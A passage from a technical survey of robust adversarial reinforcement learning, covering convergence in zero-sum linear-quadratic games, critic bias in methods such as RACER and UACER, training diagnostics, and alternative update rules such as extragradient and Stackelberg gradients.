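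The scalar system helps explain why they often work. At the equilibrium, the natural-gradient version of the matrix M from the local convergence test has eigenvalues of about −4.5 and −13.9. Both are real and negative, so players that start near the equilibrium converge to it without circling for any step size below 0.14. For larger systems, small enough steps also converge locally whenever R_w − CᵀPC is positive definite at the equilibrium, because each player's own curvature then pulls it back and the coupling between the players only rotates them.

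Simultaneous updates do not destabilise the controller in this example, even from the bad start at K = −4.6. With a step size of 0.005, K enters the robustly stabilising range after about ten steps, while L is still below 0.3. The protagonist therefore corrects K before the adversary learns to exploit the weakness, which was impossible when the adversary learned first. Robust stability at the start is thus sufficient for the double loop but not necessary for every update rule.

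These results rely on the two players having exactly opposite costs. Mazumdar (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, constructed linear games with other cost structures in which simultaneous policy gradient fails to converge to the equilibrium, even when it starts nearby, and ends in a cycle. All stationary points in those games are Nash equilibria, so that property alone does not guarantee convergence.

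Most of the later progress concerns nested algorithms, in which one player solves its problem before the other takes a step. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) proved convergence for three such methods, but only with a projection step and under the assumption that Q − LᵀR_wL is positive definite at the equilibrium. The scalar system violates this assumption, since 1 − 2.0736 × 0.88² is about −0.6. Bu and colleagues later removed both requirements and showed that either player can be the slower one, given a suitable starting point.

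When the matrices A, B and C are unknown, the learner has to estimate gradients from trials. *Learning Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games with Improved Sample Complexity and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Wu, Barakat and colleagues, 2023) proves that a nested method then needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the equilibrium. With exact gradients, the error of the latest policy shrinks by a constant factor per step, which improves on O(1/N). Wu's 2023 master's thesis, which has the same title, reports that the best earlier method needed about 1/ε⁹ samples. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the nested method needs a hundred samples and the earlier method needs a billion.

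These results are for tasks with a fixed number of steps. According to the thesis, every pair of policies counts as stable in such a task, because the state cannot grow without bound in finitely many steps. The theorem therefore does not show that a controller is stable if it runs indefinitely. The protagonist still needs a suitable starting point, because the worst-case cost can be infinite even in a task of fixed length.

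Another approach, used in *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Wang, Sun and Malikopoulos, 2026), is to estimate the matrices from data and compute both policies from the fitted model. A fitted model may describe a game with no stable equilibrium even if the true system has one. The algorithm therefore moves from the last acceptable model towards the new estimate only as far as the equilibrium stays stable with a set margin. The accumulated excess cost grows in proportion to √T over T steps, so the average excess per step goes to zero. The algorithm needs an acceptable model to start from, much as the double loop needs a robustly stabilising controller.

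The two-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires each player's squared gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the gap to its best response, fails for this system when the policies are unrestricted. At L = −2.56 the protagonist has no best response and the gap is infinite, while the gradient at K = −6.6 is finite. *Global Convergence and Variance-Reduced Optimization for a Class of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2020) shows that alternating gradient steps converge quickly under the condition, and *Online Min-Max Optimization* (2026) lists zero-sum linear-quadratic games as an example. But the condition can hold here only if one restricts the policies to a region where both players' problems have solutions, and keeping the updates in such a region is the original difficulty.

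*Reinforcement Learning Method for Zero-Sum Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games in Infinite Horizons* (2026) surveys established simultaneous-update algorithms for linear H-infinity control in continuous time. These algorithms are a form of dynamic programming, so their convergence does not show whether gradient descent-ascent converges. None of this later work proves global convergence for simultaneous policy-gradient updates when the task has no time limit.

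### Nonlinear robots and bounded pushes

A reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues pointed out that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice. The adversary is also unusual, because its push is proportional to the state and has no upper limit. RARL caps the push. In the linear system, a push capped at w̄ can't destabilise the controller at K = −4.6, and the state settles no further than 0.41w̄ from zero.

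Real motors have limits too, which brings the danger back. If the command u cannot exceed 1 in size, the motor can remove at most 0.45 from the state in one step, while the state grows by 1.7 times its current size. Beyond x ≈ 0.26, no controller can recover, even if the disturbance stops. A capped disturbance that takes the state past this point does the same damage as an unlimited one. A walking robot reaches the equivalent point when it leans too far to regain its balance. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) observes that in systems that are hard to stabilise, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable policy, and that such an adversary can even leave the policy less robust.

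The protagonist has an incentive to let the state grow only if its own objective includes a penalty on w, as it does in Morimoto and Doya's method but not in RARL. Without the penalty, a milder version of the problem remains. If the protagonist's objective penalises only the state and its own commands, its best response to L = −2.56 is K = −4.23, which is well outside the robustly stabilising range. This controller also relies on the adversary's push. Without the push its cost is 52, compared with 32 for the best ordinary controller. Long protagonist blocks against one frozen adversary carry this risk in nonlinear tasks too, because the argument does not assume linear dynamics.

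With a neural network policy, the H-infinity norm has no simple formula. One can compute it for a linear approximation around an operating point such as standing upright, but the result holds only near that point. Lee and Lee, who apply the H-infinity game to a quadrotor, also note that the game is equivalent to the original control problem only under special conditions such as linearity. In practice, one can instead train an adversary against the frozen starting policy, as when choosing the first disturbance bound. If the policy survives, that is weaker evidence than a norm below 1, because the adversary may have missed the worst push.

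## What learned critics and changing data add, and what to watch during a run

The failures described so far can occur even when both players follow exact gradients. A deep actor-critic program must estimate its gradients, using critics that learn from recorded data while both policies change. Errors in these estimates can make training fail even in a game where exact gradients would lead to convergence.

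### A target that moves with both policies

A one-state example shows how outdated a critic's value estimate can become. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 per step until it falls, and nothing afterwards. If the chance of falling is 0.1 per cent at each step, the return at γ = 0.99 is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 91. The adversary then learns a push that raises the chance to 2 per cent. The return drops to about 34, although the protagonist has not changed.

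The critic can't reach the new value quickly because its targets come from its own slowly changing target network. Even if it fits every target perfectly, at τ = 0.005 an update removes only 0.005 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.98), or about 0.015 per cent, of the remaining error. Halving the error takes about 4,650 updates. In the SAC runs described earlier, each player trains for about 2,500 updates before the other takes over, so the protagonist's critic would correct only about a third of the error before the adversary changes again. A larger τ speeds up the correction but makes the targets depend more on the critic's most recent errors.

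*MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) treats the critic as a third player whose objective, the Bellman error, depends on both actors. It proves convergence from nearby starting points if the critic's steps shrink toward zero relative to the actors' and the adversary learns sufficiently faster than the protagonist. The theorem does not cover the runs in *UACER*, where the critic's learning rate is three times the actors', or in *Taming the Adversary*, where it is ten times the actors'.

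### Old transitions and the missing disturbance

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) gives each critic every player's action as input, largely because a critic given only its own player's action learns inaccurate values from transitions recorded against earlier versions of the opponents.

The size of the error depends on how much old data the buffer holds. In UACER's runs the buffers never discard data, so after 100 iterations only 1 per cent of the protagonist's data involves the latest adversary. Suppose that adversary makes the robot fall 2 per cent of the time and all earlier ones 0.1 per cent. The average over the buffer is 0.12 per cent, and a critic Q(s, a) that fits this data perfectly predicts a return of 89 instead of 34. More updates on the same data do not correct this error. In effect, the protagonist trains against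 an opponent that switches to a random old adversary at every step. This may preserve its ability to handle old pushes, but does little to prepare it for the latest adversary.

A critic Q(s, a, w) can reuse the old transitions, but its training data must still include pushes similar to the current adversary's. The critic's target also still changes, because the later return depends on both current policies. The survey *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) concludes that an agent trained with such a critic perceives its environment as stationary, which is true of a single transition but not of the return.

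A critic that takes both actions as input can also make the policy gradient noisier. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) prove for cooperative teams that a critic with access to every agent's actions gives the same expected policy gradient as separate critics, but with higher variance. The proof does not account for the difficulty of learning the critics, which stale data makes worse. With a deterministic adversary, the extra variance should be small because the state already determines the adversary's action w.

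If nobody can measure the disturbance, the program can instead label each transition with the training iteration in which it was collected and give that label to the critic. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested this kind of label, called a "fingerprint", in StarCraft. It also tested reweighting old transitions by how likely the other agents' current policies are to repeat the recorded actions. As the policies became less random, most weights shrank towards zero, so few transitions contributed to learning. Combining the two methods worked no better than using the fingerprint alone.

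### Data full of falls

If an episode lasts 500 steps and the adversary knocks the robot over at step 50, 90 per cent of the recorded steps may show the robot on the floor. If a fall ends the episode, the buffer instead fills with short episodes and contains little normal walking.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, which introduces RACER, illustrates this on the Walker-Run task. It plots 50,000 randomly chosen training steps by torso height, uprightness and forward speed. Under ordinary adversarial training, the points are widely scattered, and many show a low, tilted and nearly motionless robot. With RACER's modified adversary, the points form a compact cluster of upright, moving states. A robot that walks better will also produce more upright states, so the plots do not prove that better data caused better learning.

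A policy can also learn from falls. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with a two-legged runner, the adversary sometimes tipped the robot over. The policy trained with MAGICS learned to turn the fall into a roll and get the robot back on its feet, while the comparison policy left it wriggling on the ground. Falls are uninformative mainly when the robot has no way to recover or has not yet learned to move.

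RACER discourages the adversary from causing falls by changing its reward to

r_a = −(r_p + R(s)),

where r_p is the protagonist's reward and R(s) measures how close the robot is to losing control. For Walker-Run,

R(s) = β₁ max(0, 1.2 − height) + β₂ max(0, 1 − uprightness) + β₃ max(0, speed − 2),

with non-negative weights β. The stated purpose is to suppress destructive pushes when the protagonist is already in danger. The printed sign is consistent with this, because R is never negative and the adversary maximises r_a, so risky states cost it reward.

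However, R depends only on the state, so a strong push brings no extra penalty unless it leads to a riskier state. If the robot is on the floor, the adversary may even gain by helping it up. The two rewards now add up to −R(s) instead of zero, so an adversary that optimises r_a no longer looks for the protagonist's worst case. The thresholds are also strict. Uprightness cannot exceed 1, so any lean counts as risk, and any speed above 2 does too, although the task is to run. The program learns the weights β during training. If it trained them on the adversary's objective, they would shrink as far as their constraints allow, since R can only reduce the adversary's reward.

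The best evidence for weakening attacks in risky states is a comparison on Walker-Run, where doing so produced higher returns and less variation between seeds than ignoring risk. Strengthening the attacks in those states destabilised training. A driving experiment in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also supports using a game that is not zero-sum. A policy trained in such a game had no failures against a newly trained adversary, while RARL policies received about as much reward as an ordinary policy. But the successful policy also used a different learning method, neural fictitious self-play, so the change of reward may not account for all of the improvement.

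### When the critics disagree

SAC trains two critics and uses the lower prediction in its targets. For predictions q₀ and q₁,

min(q₀, q₁) = (q₀ + q₁)/2 − |q₀ − q₁|/2,

so any disagreement lowers the target. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the minimum is too low by 0.56σ on average. Each target builds on the estimate for the next state, so at γ = 0.99 the bias can accumulate to about 56σ. In tasks that pay at most 1 per step, no discounted return exceeds 100, and an error of σ = 1 could hide more than half of it. In practice the overestimation that the minimum is meant to correct pushes the other way. RACER's paper argues that an adversary increases the disagreement until underestimation dominates.

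RACER therefore adds a penalty to the critics' loss,

λ E[ (q₀ − q₁)² / (4(S + δ)) ],

where S is the average size of the predictions and δ is a small constant. The paper calls this approximately scale-invariant. But multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the Bellman loss by 100 and the penalty by only ten, so the division by S makes the balance between them depend on the reward scale.

The penalty also looks far too weak to matter. Returns of about 250 over 500 steps on Walker-Run suggest critic predictions of around 50. With predictions of that size and the recommended λ = 10⁻⁴, the squared gap between the critics has a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁷, while each critic's Bellman error has a weight of 1. The penalty would close about a millionth of the gap. Yet the sweep over λ seems to show an effect. Each entry below is the average return under changed physical parameters, with its standard deviation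 over five seeds.

| λ | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 214 ± 48 | 93 ± 131 | 233 ± 35 | 295 ± 28 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 239 ± 55 | 67 ± 63 | 232 ± 33 | 294 ± 23 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 264 ± 46 | 132 ± 144 | 241 ± 21 | 301 ± 36 |
| 10⁻³ | 205 ± 56 | 88 ± 58 | 221 ± 21 | 285 ± 16 |
| 10⁻² | 216 ± 49 | 122 ± 34 | 240 ± 26 | 298 ± 36 |

Most differences are smaller than the standard deviations, and a hundredfold stronger penalty does little better than none. But the same λ performs best in all four tasks, which would happen only once in 125 times if λ made no difference. One possible explanation is that the code weights the penalty more heavily than the printed formula does. Anyone reimplementing RACER should check that the penalty reduces the disagreement.

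UACER instead trains five critics per player and uses their disagreement to raise the estimate. The critics start from different random weights and use randomly assigned activation functions to keep them diverse. Their combined prediction, used for both the targets and the actor, is

mean + β(n) × standard deviation, with β(n) = 0.85 e^(−3n/N) + 0.15,

at iteration n of N. The factor β starts near 1, which encourages each player to try actions with uncertain outcomes. It falls to 0.34 halfway through and 0.19 at the end. With the same normal errors as before, the final estimate is too high by about 0.18σ, a third of the size of SAC's underestimate. The adversary applies the same rule to its own reward, so it is optimistic about the harm it can do.

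The paper's convergence theorem offers little support. It assumes that every critic is unbiased, which is the property in doubt, and its proof treats the average of five critics as error-free. It also takes the final β to be 0.15, but β ends at 0.19 however long training lasts. The paper separately claims that UACER inherits convergence to a Nash equilibrium from RARL, but RARL has no such guarantee.

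The ablations are more informative. Replacing the optimistic estimate with the minimum of the five critics hurt performance most in all four tasks. This comparison is harsh because the minimum of five is too low by 1.16σ, twice as much as SAC's minimum of two. But on Hopper-Hop, the decaying bonus also beat a plain average and a constant bonus. Using only two critics hurt performance in most tasks, and removing the diversity measures hurt it mainly on Hopper-Hop and the sparse cart-pole task. Performance generally improved with up to five critics, then levelled off or declined as the number rose to ten.

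### What the final scores support

After training, both papers freeze the protagonist and train a new adversary against it. The table gives returns against this new adversary, except in the SAC column. Both methods build on QARL, which gradually strengthens the adversary.

| Task | SAC, tested without an adversary | RARL | QARL | *UACER* | RACER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker-Run | 261 ± 56 | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 342 ± 8 | 300 ± 47 |
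| Cheetah-Run | 275 ± 62 | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 313 ± 30 | 310 ± 27 |
| Cartpole-Swingup Sparse | – | 107 ± 183 | 111 ± 189 | 335 ± 7 | – |
| Hopper-Hop | – | 14 ± 16 | 9 ± 8 | 97 ± 17 | – |
| Hopper-Stand | 119 ± 160 | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | – | 190 ± 191 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 498.5 ± 0.3 | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | – | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

The UACER and RACER papers report identical baseline figures on Walker-Run and Cheetah-Run, so these are not independent replications. The UACER paper labels the ± values as standard errors, and the RACER paper labels them as standard deviations. They must be standard deviations, because one of them is 189 and the standard error of five returns between 0 and 500 cannot exceed 123.

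RACER has the highest mean in all four tasks among the methods its paper compares, which do not include UACER. However, its lead over the next best method is always smaller than RACER's own standard deviation. Reliably detecting its 42-point lead over RARL on Walker-Run would take a little over 20 seeds per method, and RACER used five. *Taming the Adversary* used 20 seeds with significance tests, and found no significant difference between its method and the best baseline on its easier pendulum task.

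The SAC scores don't show how SAC copes with an adversary. The RACER paper explains that SAC has no adversary of its own, but the test could still train one against the frozen SAC policy, as it does for every other method. Cartpole-Balance is also a poor measure of robustness, because SAC, RARL, QARL and RACER all score within about 2 points of the maximum of 500.

The evidence for UACER is stronger. On Walker-Run and Hopper-Hop, its lead over the best baseline is large compared with the spread. Its lead is suggestive on the sparse cart-pole task, where most baseline runs probably never learned to swing the pole up, and could easily be due to chance on Cheetah-Run. UACER also scores higher than RACER on the two tasks that appear in both papers.

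UACER's paper also measures training stability by the average percentage drop in return between successive evaluations. UACER's average drop is about half that of the next-best method on Walker-Run (1.7 against 3.2 per cent) and the sparse cart-pole (17 against 36 per cent), but it ranks fifth of six methods on Cheetah-Run.

The UACER experiments don't include plain SAC trained with the same five critics. This control is important because optimistic critics encourage exploration, which may help on sparse rewards with or without an adversary. The comparison would show how much of the gain depends on adversarial training.

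### What to watch during a run

The return during training is a poor guide to progress. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that a high return may only mean that the adversary is weak, and a low one may only mean that the protagonist is weak. They therefore chose their training settings by testing on a separate set of masses and friction coefficients.

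During a run, it helps to track the protagonist's return against the current adversary, against a frozen earlier adversary, and with no adversary. The measurements should use the same starting states and be taken at the same point in each training cycle. If the return against the current adversary falls but the other two do not, the drop is harmless because the adversary is improving. If the return against the current adversary rises while the return against the earlier one falls, the protagonist is forgetting how to handle the earlier adversary.

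Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, distinguish progress against current opponents, against past opponents and against all possible opponents. They evolved predator and prey robots, saved both at intervals, and tested every saved predator against every saved prey. Such a grid exposes cycling that a single curve can hide. In the bracing game, for example, suppose the players circle at a distance of 1 from the equilibrium, and the program saves both every quarter of a lap. The scores are then:

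| | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 | Adversary 3 | Adversary 4 | Adversary 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protagonist 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Protagonist 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Protagonist 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Protagonist 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Protagonist 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Protagonist 3 loses to adversary 1, which both earlier protagonists beat, and protagonist 5 has fallen back to protagonist 1's level. If training were making real progress, later protagonists would score at least as well as earlier ones against nearly every adversary. Averaging each row would hide this pattern. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) describes a strategy that beats 499 of 500 opponents and so ranks above one that beats 498, even if it loses to that second strategy head to head. A five-by-five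 grid with ten 500-step episodes per cell requires 125,000 simulator steps, an eighth of a UACER run, but no learning updates.

Adding adversaries from other runs makes the grid a harder test. In Wang and colleagues' pendulum tournament, one controller won 79 per cent of games against the adversary it had trained with, but 67 per cent against an adversary from a variant of the method. A full test with newly trained adversaries can wait until the end of the run.

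The share of adversary actions at the disturbance bound is also worth logging. A high share may be fine, since the strongest push may well be the one that harms the protagonist most. But many networks limit their output with a tanh function, whose slope is only 0.02 when the output reaches 99 per cent of the bound. This shrinks the adversary's gradient about fiftyfold and may leave the adversary unable to change direction when the protagonist adapts.

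Critics trained on the same outdated data can all make the same wrong prediction, so their predictions should also match the discounted returns from fresh episodes, not just each other. If each player has its own critic and the game is zero-sum, the two players' predicted values for the same state should add up to roughly zero, apart from entropy bonuses. A clearly negative sum suggests that taking the minimum across critics has made both players' value estimates too low.

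| Symptom | Measurement | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The adversary makes almost no difference | Return against the current adversary and with none | A weak or stuck adversary, or a bound that is too small |
| The protagonist improves against the current adversary but forgets earlier ones | Return against the current adversary and a frozen earlier one | Overfitting to the current adversary, possibly the start of a cycle |
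| Old weaknesses return | Grid of saved protagonists against saved adversaries | Cycling |
| The protagonist gets worse when the adversary is absent | Return with no adversary | Reliance on the adversary's push, or excessive caution because the bound is too large |
| All three returns stay near the level of immediate failure | Share of stored steps in which the robot is on the floor | An adversary that is too strong, or a learner that cannot solve the task at all |
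| The adversary repeats the same push after the protagonist adapts | Share of adversary actions within 1 per cent of the bound, and how often they change sign | A saturated output layer |
| The critics drift apart | Average gap between their predictions, divided by the average prediction | Too little data near the current policies; with a minimum, underestimation follows |
| The critics agree but are wrong | Predicted return minus the discounted return in fresh episodes | Outdated transitions, a slow target network or accumulated bias |
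| Some seeds succeed and others fail completely | Final return of each seed, listed separately | Sensitivity to the starting weights or to early data, which an average hides |

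## Changing the update rule

If the saved policies from a run keep cycling, a smaller learning rate may only slow the cycle down. Researchers have proposed several update rules that account for the other player's response, and one that adds noise to the parameters. Most of these rules fix at least one of the failures in small games, but the evidence from robot tasks is thinner, and some of it is negative.

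### A faster adversary

The simplest change gives the adversary a larger step size than the protagonist:

θ ← θ + η J_θ and φ ← φ − kη J_φ, with k > 1,

where J_θ and J_φ are the two gradients. Alternatively, the adversary can take several steps for each protagonist step, in an inner loop. Both versions try to keep the adversary near its best response.

Suppose each protagonist step moves the adversary's best response by a distance d, and each adversary step closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The gap left after the adversary updates then settles at 9d. Doubling the adversary's step size, so that each step closes a fifth of the gap, reduces this to 4d. Using an inner loop of five adversary steps per protagonist step, at the original step size, reduces it to about 1.4d. Unlike the inner loop, a larger step size requires no extra computation.

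*Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same idea outside adversarial training, letting a fast follower track its best response to a slow leader. This assumes that the follower has a single best response, which moves smoothly as the leader changes. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which concerns training on people's preferences, a penalty for straying from a reference policy guarantees the follower a unique best response. A robot's adversary usually has no such penalty, and it may have two equally harmful attacks. The convergence theorems described earlier also require either a very large speed ratio or step sizes that shrink during training.

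The assumption fails in the bracing game J = θφ when θ and φ have no limits, because the adversary can always do more harm by pushing further and so has no best response. If the adversary learns ten times faster than the protagonist, 100 simultaneous steps at η = 0.1 multiply the distance from the equilibrium by roughly 100, compared with 1.64 at equal speeds. If φ is instead limited to values between −1 and 1 and the inner loop runs to completion, the protagonist settles within 0.1 of θ = 0.

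In deep reinforcement learning, the evidence for a faster adversary is poor. Tessler and colleagues got worse policies when they gave the adversary extra updates. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the adversary that blocked the highway took three updates for each one the protagonist took.

### Extragradient and optimistic updates

In the extragradient method, both players take a trial step, measure their gradients at the trial point, return to where they started and take the real step with the new gradients:

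θ̃ = θ + η J_θ(θ, φ) and φ̃ = φ − η J_φ(θ, φ)

θ′ = θ + η J_θ(θ̃, φ̃) and φ′ = φ − η J_φ(θ̃, φ̃).

On J = θφ this works out to

θ′ = (1 − η²)θ + ηφ and φ′ = (1 − η²)φ − ηθ,

which multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴. At η = 0.1, 100 steps shrink the distance to 0.61 of its initial value. The formula also shows why the method helps. It is identical to a plain simultaneous update with an extra pull of strength η towards the equilibrium.

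The method needs two gradients per player per step. With a replay buffer, this roughly doubles the computation for the actors. With PPO, it can also double the simulation, because the second gradient requires trajectories from the trial policies.

Optimistic updates avoid this cost by using the last change in the gradient as a forecast of the next:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + 2η J_θ(θ_t, φ_t) − η J_θ(θ_{t−1}, φ_{t−1}),

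with the signs reversed for the adversary. The program only has to store the previous gradient. On the bracing game at η = 0.1, the distance again shrinks to 0.61 in 100 steps.

Neither rule escapes a bad stationary point. Where both slopes are zero, the trial step goes nowhere and the stored gradients are zero too.

Kamalaruban and colleagues tested Extra-Adam, which combines extragradient with the Adam optimiser, as a baseline on eight robot tasks. Under changes of mass and friction, it proved less robust than their own method, described below. That is weak evidence against extragradient, and there seems to be little other evidence from adversarial training with neural networks. (Their printed pseudocode for plain extragradient uses the protagonist's gradient in the adversary's final step, which a reader copying it should correct.)

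*Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Wei and Chi, 2021), which RACER's paper lists among attempts to stabilise adversarial training, combines extragradient with a bonus for random play. The bracing game shows why the combination makes sense. If both players receive an entropy bonus with weight τ, the objective near the equilibrium is approximately

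J = θφ − τθ²/2 + τφ²/2.

This has the curvature that the original game lacks. At τ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, even plain simultaneous updates shrink the distance to 0.61 in 100 steps, and extragradient shrinks it to 0.22. The drawback is that the bonus usually moves the equilibrium towards more random play, although it does not in the bracing game, where the equilibrium is already as random as possible.

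SAC already gives both players an entropy bonus, although SAC's automatic adjustment can reduce its weight to almost zero. The bonus applies to the players' action distributions and only indirectly to their network parameters, so it is uncertain how much curvature the bonus adds in a robot task.

### The Stackelberg gradient

The protagonist can also calculate how the adversary's best response will move, without waiting for the adversary to get there. Let φ*(θ) be the best response. If it is a minimum inside the allowed range, then J_φ(θ, φ*(θ)) = 0. Differentiating this with respect to θ gives

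J_φθ + J_φφ dφ*/dθ = 0, so dφ*/dθ = −J_φφ⁻¹ J_φθ.

By the chain rule, the protagonist's total derivative is

dJ/dθ = J_θ − J_θφ J_φφ⁻¹ J_φ.

In practice the program evaluates this at the adversary's current φ. For the earlier example J = θ² − 5θφ + φ², the result is

(2θ − 5φ) + (5/2)(2φ − 5θ) = −10.5θ,

which does not depend on φ. The protagonist therefore heads for the local minimax point at θ = 0 even if both players use the same step size, whereas plain simultaneous updates spiral away from it.

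In a zero-sum game, J_φ is zero when the adversary is exactly at its best response, so the correction vanishes and the Stackelberg gradient equals the ordinary one. The correction matters only while the adversary has not yet reached its best response to the current policy.

The inverse of J_φφ becomes very large when J_φφ has eigenvalues near zero, and it doesn't exist in the bracing game, where J_φφ is exactly zero. The usual fix is to replace J_φφ with J_φφ + λI. If λ is very large, the correction disappears, leaving the ordinary policy gradient. Huang and colleagues point out that at somewhat smaller values the update resembles LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"), in which a player anticipates one gradient step by its opponent. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through that step for the bracing game. The protagonist expects the adversary to move to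 φ − ηθ, so it climbs θ(φ − ηθ), whose slope is φ − 2ηθ. The extra term, −2ηθ, pulls θ toward zero with a strength that is again proportional to η. With λ = 1, the Stackelberg gradient is φ − θ, so the pull no longer depends on the step size.

Computing all of this takes a lot of time and memory. An adversary with three layers of 256 units has about 140,000 parameters, so J_φφ has about 20 billion entries and takes up roughly 80 gigabytes in single precision. *Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids building the matrix by using the conjugate gradient method, which solves the linear system using only matrix-vector products computed by automatic differentiation. *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025) develops a method that uses no second derivatives.

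Dai and colleagues also replace the follower's second-derivative matrix with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the policy's action probabilities change with its parameters. The Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so adding λI always makes it safe to invert. On one task, this version scored about 6,000, compared with 2,500 for the raw second derivatives. Performance was steady for λ between 0.5 and 10 but fell when λ was zero or infinite. Across their tasks, with seven seeds each, the method beat the strongest baseline by 21 per cent on average.

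These experiments are encouraging about the computation, but they did not include an adversary. The leader designed a robot's body and the follower learned to control it, so the two largely shared a goal. The sign in the printed formula also needs care. The follower maximises its objective, so the curvature is negative at the optimum. Replacing that curvature with a positive matrix should reverse the sign of the correction, but the printed formula keeps the old sign. This problem does not arise for an adversary that minimises J, because J_φφ is then positive at the best response.

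The mixed derivative J_θφ is another obstacle. Yu, Gehring and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning: A Constrained Game-theoretic Approach*, show that a program can estimate it from trajectories:

J_θφ = E[ G · (Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)) (Σ_t ∇_φ log μ_φ(w_t | s_t))ᵀ ],

where G is the total reward. Multiplying two sums over a whole episode makes the estimate noisy. With deterministic actors, it's tempting to differentiate the joint critic twice instead. But a critic built from ReLU units is piecewise linear, so its mixed second derivative in a and w is zero almost everywhere, and the correction silently disappears. A smooth activation function such as tanh avoids this.

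### RRL-Stack, which also changes the objective

Huang and colleagues combined the Stackelberg gradient with a new goal for the adversary and called the result RRL-Stack. The protagonist still maximises its return J(θ, φ), but the adversary maximises

−α J(θ, φ) + (1 − α) V*(φ),

where V*(φ) is the highest return that any protagonist could earn against φ. (This α is unrelated to the strength of an action-robust adversary.) The second term rewards the adversary for keeping the task solvable. At α = 1 the game is zero-sum. At α = 0.5 the adversary maximises the protagonist's regret, the gap between the best possible return and the actual one. At α = 0 it just makes the task as easy as it can for an ideal protagonist.

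Nobody knows V*(φ) exactly, so a third policy, the oracle, estimates it. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Collect trajectories for the protagonist and for the oracle, both against the current adversary.
2. Update the protagonist with the damped Stackelberg gradient.
3. Update the adversary with the weighted sum of its two policy gradients.
4. Train the oracle against the new adversary until it stops improving.

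The last step can easily dominate the cost, since it amounts to solving a small reinforcement learning problem in every iteration.

The program can also choose α automatically. If g₁ is the adversary's gradient for lowering the protagonist's return and g₂ is its gradient for raising the oracle's, the program picks the α between 0 and 1 that minimises |αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂|², then smooths the result over time. This gives more weight to the shorter gradient. For example, if the two are at right angles and g₁ is twice as long as g₂, α is only 0.2.

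The new objective gives up the worst-case guarantee, and it can reward a protagonist for performing worse. Suppose the adversary can choose an easy environment, where the best possible return is 10, or a hard one, where it is 4. A protagonist that earns 9 in the easy environment and 2 in the hard one has regrets of 1 and 2, so an adversary with α = 0.5 chooses the hard environment and the protagonist gets 2. A protagonist that earns 7 and 2 has regrets of 3 and 2, so the adversary chooses the easy environment and the protagonist gets 7. The second protagonist scores higher on the objective, though it does worse in the easy environment and no better in the hard one. The Stackelberg gradient is designed to find such advantages, because it accounts for how the adversary will react. Huang and colleagues don't report this happening. Training the protagonist to minimise regret, instead of to maximise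 its return, would remove the incentive.

The first experiment was the highway task, in which the zero-sum adversary blocked the lane by controlling the aggressiveness of another car. Under RRL-Stack with α = 0.5, the protagonist learned to enter the middle lane and then immediately move to the left lane, out of the other car's way. It also did much better than the zero-sum policy and an ordinary policy when the other car's aggressiveness varied from 0 to 10. But the zero-sum baseline used a different objective as well as a different update rule, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement over that baseline.

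The lunar lander experiments come closer to doing so. The adversary delayed each engine command by up to 10 steps, and the tests used a fixed delay. RRL-Stack beat the baselines most clearly at delays of 0 to 3 steps. Beyond 4 steps, every method scored poorly.

One ablation kept the Stackelberg gradient and varied α. Policies trained with α at 0.4 or 0.5 were robust, those at 0 were not, and those at 0.6 or 1 were too cautious. Tuning α automatically worked about as well as the best fixed values. The game is zero-sum at α = 1, so the Stackelberg gradient alone did not prevent excessive caution on this task.

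The other ablation fixed α at 0.5 and varied the update rule. Training with the Stackelberg gradient was more stable and had much less variance than training with one-for-one alternation or with three adversary updates per protagonist update. This is the most direct evidence that the gradient itself helps. It comes from one task with four discrete actions and five seeds per method, and each seed's score averages 48 episodes.

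### Competitive mirror descent

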